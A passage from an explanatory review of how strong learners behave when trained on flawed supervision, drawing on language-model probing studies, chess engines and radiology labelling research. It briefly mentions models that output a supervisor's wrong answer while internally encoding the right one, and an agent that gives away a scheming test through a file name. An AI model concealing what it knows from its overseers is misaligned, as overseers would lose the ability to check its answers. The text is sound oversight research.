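The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict Alice's answers from prompts that named her, and tested them on prompts that named Bob. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method still recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe fitted to Bob's answers and 0.87 for one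 fitted to correct answers.

A model can give the supervisor's wrong answer while still encoding the right one. In the middle layers of these models, the probes mostly matched the right answer, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead.

Each model had also trained on correct answers under Alice's name, which may have preserved its knowledge. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning learners on a weak supervisor's labels alone, then using correct answers to fit a probe to the final layer. On average, this probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the learner's own answers. However, fitting the probe required correct answers, which a human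 supervisor may not have for hard problems.

Mallen and colleagues report that fine-tuning had difficulty teaching the models some of the planted mistakes, such as identifying a region's capital by population or a book's author by first name alone, and they compare this to weak-to-strong generalization. For capitals, there may be a simpler reason. A region's largest city is often its capital, so many of Bob's labels were correct.

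If these results carry over to human supervisors, a model trained on the ratings of the code reviewer from earlier could rate leaky programs highly and still encode that they leak. A probe trained on simple programs that a better-informed person had checked might then detect leaks in harder ones. No one has shown this with real reviewers, whose mistakes are probably less regular than Bob's.

### Human labels for stronger models

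Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results with human supervisors, such as third-graders labelling data for a strong model. Later work has often still used a small model instead of a human. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, combines labels from several weak models and, like Burns and colleagues, treats these models as a simulation of human supervision.

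Wen, Ankner and colleagues did use human labels. In one experiment, the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, which language models do much better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 pairs for use as examples in the prompt, and were right 53.8% of the time. On another 100 pairs, used to estimate human ability, they were right 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% accuracy with correct labels, but less with the annotators' labels. Those labels were so close to chance that they contained little information of any kind, so it is unclear whether the model did worse because it copied human misconceptions or because it had almost nothing to learn from.

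The team also trained Llama on crowd workers' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The trained model agreed with the majority of four raters 65.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% when it was trained on labels from the coherence method. As in the reward-modelling test by Burns and colleagues, the model was scored against human opinion. Only one rater labelled each training pair, so the difference may come from ordinary disagreement between individuals.

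In their largest comparison, the team trained two chat assistants based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model built on the kind of human labels Anthropic uses in production, and the other from a reward model built without human labels. The two assistants scored about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where the team suspects the human labels were more accurate. This would fit the view that human labels are most useful where people can check the answer. But another reward model did the scoring, so its biases affect the result.

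None of these comparisons recorded which human mistakes the learner repeated, and there seems to be no direct test. Such a test would need a task that specialists can mark reliably and other people cannot, a set of labels from non-specialists, and a second set with the same number of mistakes placed at random. A learner that predicts its supervisor should do worse when trained on the non-specialists' labels than on the second set, especially on the kinds of problems non-specialists misjudge. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still recommended building experiments around tasks of this sort, mainly to test ways of helping non-specialists judge them.

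### Human approval as evidence of correctness

On some tasks, not even specialists can provide a reliable answer key. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies. On fuzzy tasks, reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. These tasks can still be easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, although they would struggle to define what makes it a bus. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so approval is poor evidence that an answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Reviewers at the time would presumably have approved of work that assumed it.

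Training on approval can make approval less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research reports contain a serious mistake, and reviewers notice the mistake in 80 of them. If training removes every kind of mistake the reviewers notice and adds no others, 20 faulty reports remain and the reviewers approve all 1,000. The share of faulty reports has fallen from 10% to 2%, but approval no longer helps anyone find the remaining mistakes.

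Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people would not make and so may not look for. For instance, an agent testing whether another model behaves deceptively might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to that model that it is being tested. Mistakes like this do not come from imitating the supervisor's labels.

In many fields, later evidence corrects a shared misjudgement. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on later evidence when judging whether an advanced AI system is safe to deploy, because the system could do catastrophic harm before anyone discovered the mistake.

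## Evidence from chess

Researchers can use chess to check some of these ideas against real human mistakes. Chess engines, which play far better than any person, can mark each move as good or bad. Websites such as Lichess, where people had played more than a billion games by 2020, record the moves of players at every level.

Each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's should score on average

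1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 100 points gives 0.64 and one of 400 points gives 0.91. This is the Rasch model again, with the opponent's rating in place of a problem's difficulty. A rating therefore treats skill as a matter of degree by design, and two players with the same rating may make quite different mistakes. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, give the average rating there as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

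### What strong players see

In a study first published in 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players, but they did not look much further ahead or consider many more possibilities. The groups differed more clearly on a memory test. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, grandmasters could put nearly all the pieces back in place, while weaker players managed far fewer.

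William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in 1973 by testing a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After seeing a position for five seconds, the master could replace about 16 pieces, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so it did not come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters store familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and recognise each group as a unit. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes chunks as groups of three or four pieces, linked in memory to typical moves. Similarly, a physicist who recognises an energy problem also knows what to try first.

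Fernand Gobet, who worked with Simon, later corrected parts of this account. Strong players do recall random positions slightly better than weak ones, but the difference is much smaller than for real positions. *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, a reply to a critic of the theory, accepts that Chase and Simon underestimated the size of chunks and players' use of long-term memory. The revised theory adds templates, which are larger structures with slots for details that vary. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* argues that templates also help players look ahead, because a player can search through templates as well as individual moves.

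Templates are better evidence of a difference in kind than small chunks. A beginner can see every piece in a three-piece chunk, and may only be slower to take it in. A template might represent a whole type of position, such as one that usually arises from a particular opening, and a beginner has no such category. But recall experiments test memory, so they do not show that beginners choose bad moves because they lack these categories.

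### How far ahead players look

Researchers still dispute how much of chess skill comes from search (working out possible moves and replies). Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' mistakes in slow and fast games and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet replied that the results were not clear-cut and could also support pattern recognition. Grandmasters still play very well when they have little time to think.

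The best evidence for a difference in depth comes from a simpler game, a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built a computer model of how people choose moves in this game and fitted it to each player. The model scores a position with a weighted count of features, such as three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising continuations. At each move it also leaves out some features at random, to imitate lapses of attention.

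Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their average strength rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning, 46 to fewer lapses of attention and −7 to changes in the feature weights, which leaves about 15 unexplained. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Among 1,000 people who played the same game on a mobile app, depth and attention also improved, as did the feature weights, perhaps because these started out worse than those of the laboratory players.

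These three components correspond roughly to different kinds of error. Lapses in the model are random errors, shallow planning causes errors of depth, and bad weights come closest to errors of representation. On this reading, the laboratory players improved almost entirely by making fewer random errors and errors of depth.

However, the model uses the same list of features for every player, so it cannot detect a player who learns to see a new one. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested many alternative versions of the model and still found deeper planning, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out further features. Five sessions of a new game are also very different from years of chess. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that the players searched deeper as they improved, but describe the game as relatively simple.

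One of the experiments complicates the idea that extra time reduces errors of depth. Players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and with more time they planned further ahead but did not play better. The fitted model suggests that they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit.

### Predicting the mistakes of weaker players

If weak players differed from strong ones only in looking less far ahead, an engine with a limited search should play like weak players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this with the engine Stockfish, limited to various depths between 1 and 15. It chose the same move as the human player 33–41% of the time. At every depth it matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches gave the best predictions for players of almost every level. This is only weak evidence that the difference isn't purely one of depth, because Stockfish also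 evaluates positions differently from people.

The team then built Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million games by players within a 100-point rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. Each network predicts the move that a player at its level will make, without searching ahead, whereas an ordinary engine looks for the best move. Across these levels, the networks predicted between 46% and 53% of moves correctly, and each did best on players close to its own band.

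Later versions of Maia are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) is a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input and was trained on 169 million games. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, predicted 57.1% of moves in 884,049 positions from fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia-3 had an advantage because its input also included the preceding positions. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

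These figures include many easy moves, such as recapturing a piece. The original Maia predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but even on blunders it almost always did better than Leela, an engine trained by self-play. Weaker players' mistakes are partly systematic, since a model given only the position and the player's level can predict some of them.

Many of the remaining moves may be unpredictable from the rating because players at the same level have different habits. According to *Matilda*, training Maia further on at least 5,000 games by one person raised its accuracy on that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points. A player can therefore consistently make a mistake that most other players don't, and a learner that trains on many players can average it out.

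A model that predicts a mistake may also encode the information needed to avoid it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when its rating input is low and finds the best move when the input is high. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal activations. The probes were about 96% accurate, and the rating input made almost no difference to their accuracy.

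The team then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. With a rating input below 1200, the model's accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the last layer only on activations from the highest rating setting still raised accuracy at the low setting to 80.0%. A last layer trained for one concept did not generally help with others, so this method requires knowing which concept matters in a position.

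This matches what Mallen and colleagues found in language models with planted mistakes, and here the mistakes come from real people. But Maia-2 also trained on strong players' games, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from weak play alone, or what the weak players themselves know. The concepts also describe only the current board, not plans several moves long.

### A model that outplayed the players it imitated

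Maia is designed to play at the level of the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained in much the same way can play better than any of the players it learned from. They first proved that exact imitation is not enough to achieve this.

Suppose that k players contribute games, and that in position x player i chooses move y with probability f<sub>i</sub>(y|x). If all the players are equally likely to supply the move in any position, a learner that imitates the data perfectly will choose moves with the average probability

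f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f<sub>1</sub>(y|x) + … + f<sub>k</sub>(y|x)]

Let R be the average quality of the moves someone chooses, such as the chance of winning after them. Quality averages in the same way as the probabilities do, so

R(f) = (1/k) × [R(f<sub>1</sub>) + … + R(f<sub>k</sub>)] ≤ the largest R(f<sub>i</sub>)

The perfect imitator is exactly as good as the average contributor and can't beat the best one.

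To do better, the learner must favour its more probable moves. Language models do this with a setting called temperature, τ, which changes each probability p<sub>y</sub> to

p<sub>y</sub><sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>z</sub> p<sub>z</sub><sup>1/τ</sup>

At a temperature of 1, the model's move probabilities stay the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always picks its most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the contributors. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best contributor at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat that contributor by always choosing its most probable move.

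Suppose that in some position Anna and Ben each play the best move 40% of the time, but otherwise Anna loses her queen and Ben loses a rook. The learner gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature of 0.1 it plays the best move about 90% of the time, although each player usually blunders. If Anna and Ben made the same blunder, the learner would give it 60%, and at a low temperature it would blunder almost every time.

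Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner can surpass the players it learns from in two cases. In the first, it learns from a single player who usually plays the best move but sometimes moves at random. In the second, it learns from specialists who each play perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest. Suppose only one of ten specialists understands a given position, which has 30 legal moves and one best move. Averaged over the specialists, the best move has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%, so the best move is still the most likely. But both proofs assume that wrong moves are random, so neither covers a misconception that several players share.

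To test the theory, the team trained three models with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games from 2023, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each game was a string of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict what came next. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed five times to produce a legal move.

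At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. For the first model, this is a rise from the bottom 5% of Lichess players to roughly the average. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed its sources, as the theory predicts. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature.

Most of the gain from lower temperatures came from a few positions. In 100 games by the weakest-trained model, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what one would expect if the model was avoiding occasional blunders. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%.

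### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players in the third dataset made less varied mistakes. They write that a player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 with added noise, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy player rated 2000. If so, players improve up to 1500 largely by making fewer scattered mistakes, and improving further requires something that voting cannot provide.

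They tested this by using entropy to measure how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Entropy is highest when players spread their choices evenly over all legal moves. On average, it was highest in the dataset with a limit of 1000 and lowest in the one with a limit of 1500.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Entropy counts variety among good moves the same as variety among bad ones, so it doesn't directly measure whether mistakes cancel out. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure also leaves out much of the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. There were only three datasets, and they differed in the players' strength as well as the variety of their moves.

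A simpler possibility is that a model of this size that plays without seeing a board reaches only about 1500 whatever it trains on. The first two models would then improve until they hit this limit, and the third would have no room to improve. Training the same model on the games of much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment shows that a learner can remove human mistakes that are less common than the right move. These could include errors of depth. If a combination is too long for most players to find, but they make different mistakes, the few who find it may still outnumber those who choose any one alternative. If most players instead choose the same tempting capture, the learner will too. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the corrected mistakes by cause, so the share of each type is unknown. They also say their result gives no evidence that a model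 can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### Other ways to surpass one's sources

Several of the same researchers extended the theory in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes three ways a learner can outperform everyone who supplied its data. They tested each by training language models on text generated by simulated experts who knew different facts about a fictional world.

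In skill denoising, contributors' independent mistakes cancel out, as in the chess experiment. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and the rest wrong at random, the learner answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Skill selection works when people mostly write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues include it because non-experts often share misconceptions, which a simple vote would preserve. Let g(a|x) be the chance that an example about x came from expert a, and let r<sub>x</sub>(a) be the quality of that expert's answers. For a learner that imitates two experts exactly to surpass both, it must be true that

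average of [r<sub>x</sub>(a) − r<sub>x</sub>(b)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

Each expert must tend to contribute more on the questions where that expert is better. This removes the earlier proof's assumption that everyone is equally likely to contribute in every position, so a learner can succeed without a low temperature. In the experiments, learners became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

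Chess players can choose openings they know, but after that they have to move in whatever position arises. Raters who must judge every answer they receive are in the same situation. Letting them skip unfamiliar questions should help, but only if they recognise when they don't know enough to judge. The code reviewer from earlier sections would not recognise this.

In skill generalization, the learner combines facts that no single expert knew together. One expert might know where a person was born, and another who governs that place. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, they answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

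### Chess puzzles with a model as supervisor

Zhang and colleagues used data from many people, while Burns and colleagues used chess to study a single weak supervisor. Each of their puzzles, also from Lichess, consists of a position and the best sequence of moves, but the models had to give only the first move. A small model trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then labelled another 50,000 to train a larger model.

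PGR was close to zero when the supervisor was one of the smallest models, but it could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the learner. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the learner grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. Some large learners with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models with no puzzle training. Those models had already been trained on many games by players rated 1800 or higher, so here the weak labels seem to have suppressed an ability the learner already had. Training through a series of intermediate models reduced the problem, as a later section describes.

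As on the other tasks, larger learners agreed with their supervisor less often, so better copying does not explain the fall in PGR. Part of the fall occurs because larger models gain more from training on correct solutions, which raises the ceiling against which PGR is measured.

These learners may have improved less than the models of Zhang and colleagues because of their training labels. Burns and colleagues always used the supervisor's most probable move as the label. This already removed the random variation that a low temperature filters out, and left the moves that the supervisor systematically preferred. A learner could improve on those moves only by using its own knowledge of chess. This explanation is an inference, since the two experiments also differ in their models, training data and measure of success.

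In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether it helps to train only on problems that the supervisor can solve. Each puzzle has a rating based on how often people solve it. The researchers trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a limit, which they set between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

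Every label was correct, so supervisor mistakes cannot explain this failure. Restricting a supervisor to easy problems would prevent many errors of depth in the labels, but the learner might still fail to apply what it learned to the hardest problems. The result is imperfect evidence about depth, because a puzzle's rating reflects how hard the whole sequence is for people, while the models had to find only the first move. Puzzles that are hard for people may also be easy for models, or vice versa.

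### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, learned without any human judgement, starting with only the rules and playing against itself. It searched through possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to predict the moves its search selected and the eventual winner. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on human experts' games. The human-trained version was better at predicting professional players' moves and at first played better, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours.

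Self-play can correct errors of every kind, including mistakes shared by all human players, because the rules determine who wins whatever anyone thinks of a move. This makes it a poor model of weak supervision, where the supervisor's opinion determines what counts as success. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with the network trained on human games also doesn't isolate the harm done by human mistakes, because AlphaGo Zero could keep generating new games at its own level, while the other network had a fixed collection.

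AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so it can be used to test whether such a learner represents chess in human terms. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues trained probes to detect human concepts at different layers of the network and stages of its training, and they found many. Litman (2026) explains in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, appeared most clearly in AlphaZero late in training and in the middle to late layers. AlphaZero cannot have copied these concepts from people, so the game probably makes them useful. A supervisor and a much stronger learner may therefore share more of their representation than their difference in strength suggests. However, a probe can detect information that the network does not use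 to choose its moves.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that were present in its own games but largely missing from human ones, and selected positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried other positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. Although the sample is very small, the result suggests that experts can learn some of the distinctions that a stronger learner makes. The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero's moves because its strength was already well established. A supervisor who is still checking whether a learner's answers are correct could not rely on those answers in the same way.

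## Evidence from medicine

Doctors' diagnoses are often checked against another doctor's opinion, because medicine has nothing like a chess engine to mark each one right or wrong. Developers who train a model to read X-rays therefore usually rely on labels from radiologists. For some patients, a tissue sample, a later test or the course of the illness shows whether the diagnosis was right, so researchers can compare models trained on doctors' opinions with those trained on other evidence. Psychologists have also studied for decades how doctors become experts, and their findings help explain the mistakes in doctors' labels.

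### Learning to read X-rays

In the 1980s, Alan Lesgold and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh compared five experienced radiologists with about twenty residents (doctors training in the specialty). Each radiologist estimated having read more than 250,000 X-rays, while no resident had read more than 12,500. Participants saw a chest X-ray for two seconds and reported what they noticed, then studied it again while thinking aloud. After giving a diagnosis, they read a little of the patient's history and could revise their report. The experienced radiologists reported more findings and connected them in longer chains of reasoning.

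An X-ray flattens a body into overlapping shadows, so the reader has to work out which structures produced them. *Radiological Expertise and Its Acquisition* (Lesgold, Glaser and colleagues, 1984) describes the ability to do this as critical to expertise. Novices had difficulty when one feature of the film belonged to two objects. They were also more likely to keep a bad interpretation after the patient's history contradicted it.

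Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone report in *Cognitive and Instructional Theories of Impasses in Learning* that residents with more than two years of training did worse than both newer residents and senior staff. Several people happened to take part in one study as junior residents and in a later one as senior residents, and they went from correct to incorrect diagnoses on the same films.

None of the physics studies found a reversal like this, and the Rasch model does not allow one if the senior residents had become more able overall. The reversal may have occurred because they had begun to replace a simple, well-practised way of reading films with a better one they had not yet mastered. However, the groups were small, and the team could not reliably produce such setbacks in 19 later laboratory experiments. If the effect is real, a more highly trained supervisor will sometimes give worse labels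 than a less trained one.

Experience made less difference in another branch of radiology, the reading of breast X-rays. Azevedo (1998), in *Expert Problem Solving in a Visual Medical Domain*, asked ten staff radiologists and ten residents to diagnose ten difficult cases. The radiologists had seen about 30,000 breast X-rays on average, while no resident had read more than 1,000. The radiologists scanned the images faster, but both groups made the same number of errors and reported similar numbers of findings. Azevedo suggests that reading breast X-rays is a tightly constrained task, which may leave less room for experts and trainees to differ.

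### Reasoning and memory

In 1986, Patel and Groen gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, and asked them to explain it. The cardiologists who made the right diagnosis reasoned forwards, using causal rules to get from the facts of the case to the disease. Those who made a wrong diagnosis often combined this with backward reasoning, starting from a hypothesis and looking for facts to fit it. Forward reasoning may be a result of recognising the disease rather than a cause of the right diagnosis, since a doctor who doesn't recognise the disease has little choice but to guess and check.

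In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) used the same case to test memory. They recruited 24 people at each of five levels: first-year students of other health sciences, medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and internists with at least two years of experience. A third of each group studied the 270-word case for three and a half minutes, a third for 75 seconds and a third for 30 seconds. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's body.

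Diagnoses became more accurate at each level of expertise. Memory for the case did not follow this pattern, although memory for positions does in chess. With three and a half minutes to study, all three groups of medical students remembered more of the case than the internists did. With 30 seconds, the students lost this advantage, and the sixth-year students and internists remembered the most. The internists recalled about as much after 30 seconds as after the longer periods.

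Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute this to encapsulation, a process in which experience packs detailed knowledge into a few broader concepts. A student who reads about fever, shaking chills and a fast pulse works out how each might arise, while an internist remembers a "septic condition", a phrase that covers 26 of the 71 statements in the case. In their written recall, the internists used about five times as many of these summaries as the sixth-year students did.

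The explanations differed in the same way. One fourth-year student made 42 statements and attributed the infection to a cat bite, although the researchers gave credit for contaminated needles. An internist with 11 years of experience made only 10 statements and didn't mention bacteria. This suggests that a detailed explanation from a supervisor is weak evidence that the supervisor is right, and that experts may leave out some of the distinctions a learner would need.

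Schmidt and Boshuizen then tested whether activating detailed knowledge improves recall. Before reading the case for 30 seconds, participants talked about endocarditis for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes. The middle groups again remembered the most, which supports the explanation.

But two of the same researchers later failed to repeat the original result. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) used four cases and nearly the same time limits. Recall rose with expertise, and less time reduced everyone's recall equally. They concluded that experts can represent a case either in detail or in summary form. A more stable finding is that the share of summarising concepts rises with expertise. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found this even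 on cases outside the doctors' own specialty.

*Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* sets out the fuller theory, in which doctors eventually organise their knowledge into illness scripts. A script links the background conditions that make a disease likely, such as age or drug use, to the fault in the body and the symptoms that follow. In *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise*, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt asked people at four levels of expertise to describe diseases or typical patients. Those at intermediate levels mentioned many of these conditions.

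Recall and interviews are indirect evidence about representation, because people may know more than they write or say. In *Case representation by medical experts, intermediates and novices for laboratory data*, Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues (2004) reported results that only partly agreed with the theory. They concluded that researchers would need a method other than free recall to find out whether experts use knowledge of a different kind.

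### Missing knowledge or biased reasoning

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues point out in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that many writers trace diagnostic errors to cognitive biases. For example, a doctor might stop looking after finding the first plausible diagnosis. In 2017, Geoffrey Norman and several other researchers reviewed the evidence and argued that gaps in knowledge deserve more of the blame. The dispute matters for supervision because a warning or extra time might correct a bias but not a gap in knowledge.

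Extra time seems to improve diagnosis less than one might expect. Sherbino and colleagues found that doctors reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones, though this may only mean that easier cases take less time. In three experiments, researchers told some participants to be careful and thorough and others to work quickly, and found no difference in accuracy. Another study found that severe time pressure increased novices' errors, but its participants also kept hearing that they were falling behind, which may have made them anxious.

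In the three studies that measured errors, training doctors to recognise biases did not reduce them either. In another experiment, a checklist of 25 possible diagnoses for the type of case improved accuracy, while a checklist that asked doctors about their own reasoning, such as whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, produced no significant benefit. Novices in the card-sorting study also did better when researchers gave them the categories. These results suggest that telling supervisors what to look for works better than telling them to think more carefully.

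Reflection can help people who already have the relevant knowledge. Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues asked doctors to list the findings that did not fit their first diagnosis and to consider alternatives. In one experiment with a similar method, deliberate analysis helped residents on complex cases but not simple ones, while it helped medical students only on simple cases. The students presumably didn't know enough to solve the complex cases, however long they thought.

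The opposing evidence comes mainly from reviews of real mistakes. Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors and linked about two-thirds of them to faulty reasoning, most often stopping too early. But Zwaan and colleagues found that specialists in diagnostic error hardly agreed on which biases were present in a case. The specialists also identified twice as many biases when they learned that the diagnosis was wrong, although the doctor's reasoning was identical.

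*Teaching Critical Thinking (2019)* disputes the 2017 argument and notes that doctors reason quickly and rarely record their steps, which makes biases hard to detect. A lack of clear evidence for biases therefore doesn't show that they are rare. Norman and the other reviewers also accepted that knowledge and bias probably both contribute, and that existing studies could not show how they interact. A doctor may stop looking too early because no other diagnosis comes to mind.

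These studies also suggest that supervisors can sometimes tell when they are wrong. Friedman and colleagues found that doctors and students were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, with many exceptions. When Monteiro and colleagues let residents reconsider cases they had already diagnosed, the residents were more likely to reopen those they had got wrong, but they changed only 8% of their incorrect diagnoses. Weighting labels by confidence might therefore remove some mistakes, but asking supervisors to reconsider their labels would probably remove few.

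### Labels from eye doctors

Diabetes can damage the retina, so clinics photograph the back of the eye to detect damage early. The first signs are often microaneurysms, small bulges in blood vessels that look like red dots. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, compared two ways of grading these photographs. In one, several ophthalmologists graded each image separately and the majority decided. In the other, called adjudication, retina specialists discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a grade.

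The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade in 193 instances. The most common reason, accounting for 36%, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms. Image artefacts accounted for 20% and misclassified haemorrhages for 16%. Measured against the adjudicated grades, the ophthalmologists' majority detected 83.8% of cases of moderate or worse disease and correctly cleared 98.1% of the other images.

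Voting is a poor way to find faint lesions. Suppose three graders each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a red dot. A majority will notice it only 35% of the time, and with eleven graders that falls to 25%. But at least one of the three will notice it 78% of the time and can point it out to the others in a discussion. Adjudication can therefore correct mistakes that voting would make worse, provided that someone sees the lesion and the others can check it.

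The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from the specialists' training. Individual specialists agreed with the adjudicated grades only slightly more than individual ophthalmologists did (weighted kappas of 0.82–0.91 and 0.80–0.84, respectively). Even this difference may be overstated, because the specialists had helped set the grades used to score them.

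Krause and colleagues then used adjudicated grades to improve a neural network. Adjudicating the entire training set would have taken too long, so they trained the network mainly on ordinary grades and used a few thousand adjudicated images to choose its settings. They also gave the network sharper images. Its AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986, and it detected 97.1% of these cases and correctly cleared 92.3% of the other images.

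Although the model was trained mostly on labels that missed lesions, it missed fewer cases than the ophthalmologists' majority, but raised more false alarms. The study introduced adjudicated grades and sharper images together, so it can't show how much the grades contributed. Sharper images matter for microaneurysms in particular, because a network can't learn to detect dots that are no longer visible in the image. A later section considers the general case for using a few expert labels.

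Another approach keeps every doctor's opinion separate. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict each doctor's grade, then learned how much weight to give each prediction. On a five-grade scale, the error rate was about 21%, compared with about 24% for a network trained on the doctors' average opinion. The method can discount a careless doctor and make use of one who is good at a certain type of image. But it learns the weights from the other doctors' opinions, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of them share.

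Doctors can make the same mistake because they were given the same information. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, studied X-rays of young children who might have bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. First, three leading specialists read 50 films twice, a week apart, without any patient history. Each specialist's two readings often differed, with a weighted kappa between 0.32 and 0.67 for four of the five signs of the disease. Much of this variation is probably random, so averaging several readings would reduce it.

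In a second experiment, the researchers paired difficult films at random with an invented history that suggested either bronchiolitis or a healthy child. The history changed both the radiologists' diagnoses and the signs they reported seeing. If ten radiologists read a film with the same misleading history, their majority diagnosis will tend to share the error. Asking them to label individual signs instead of the disease would not fully solve this, because their expectations affect both. In ordinary practice the history is usually genuine and can improve a diagnosis, so hiding it from graders can also make their diagnoses less accurate.

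### Labels that measure the wrong thing

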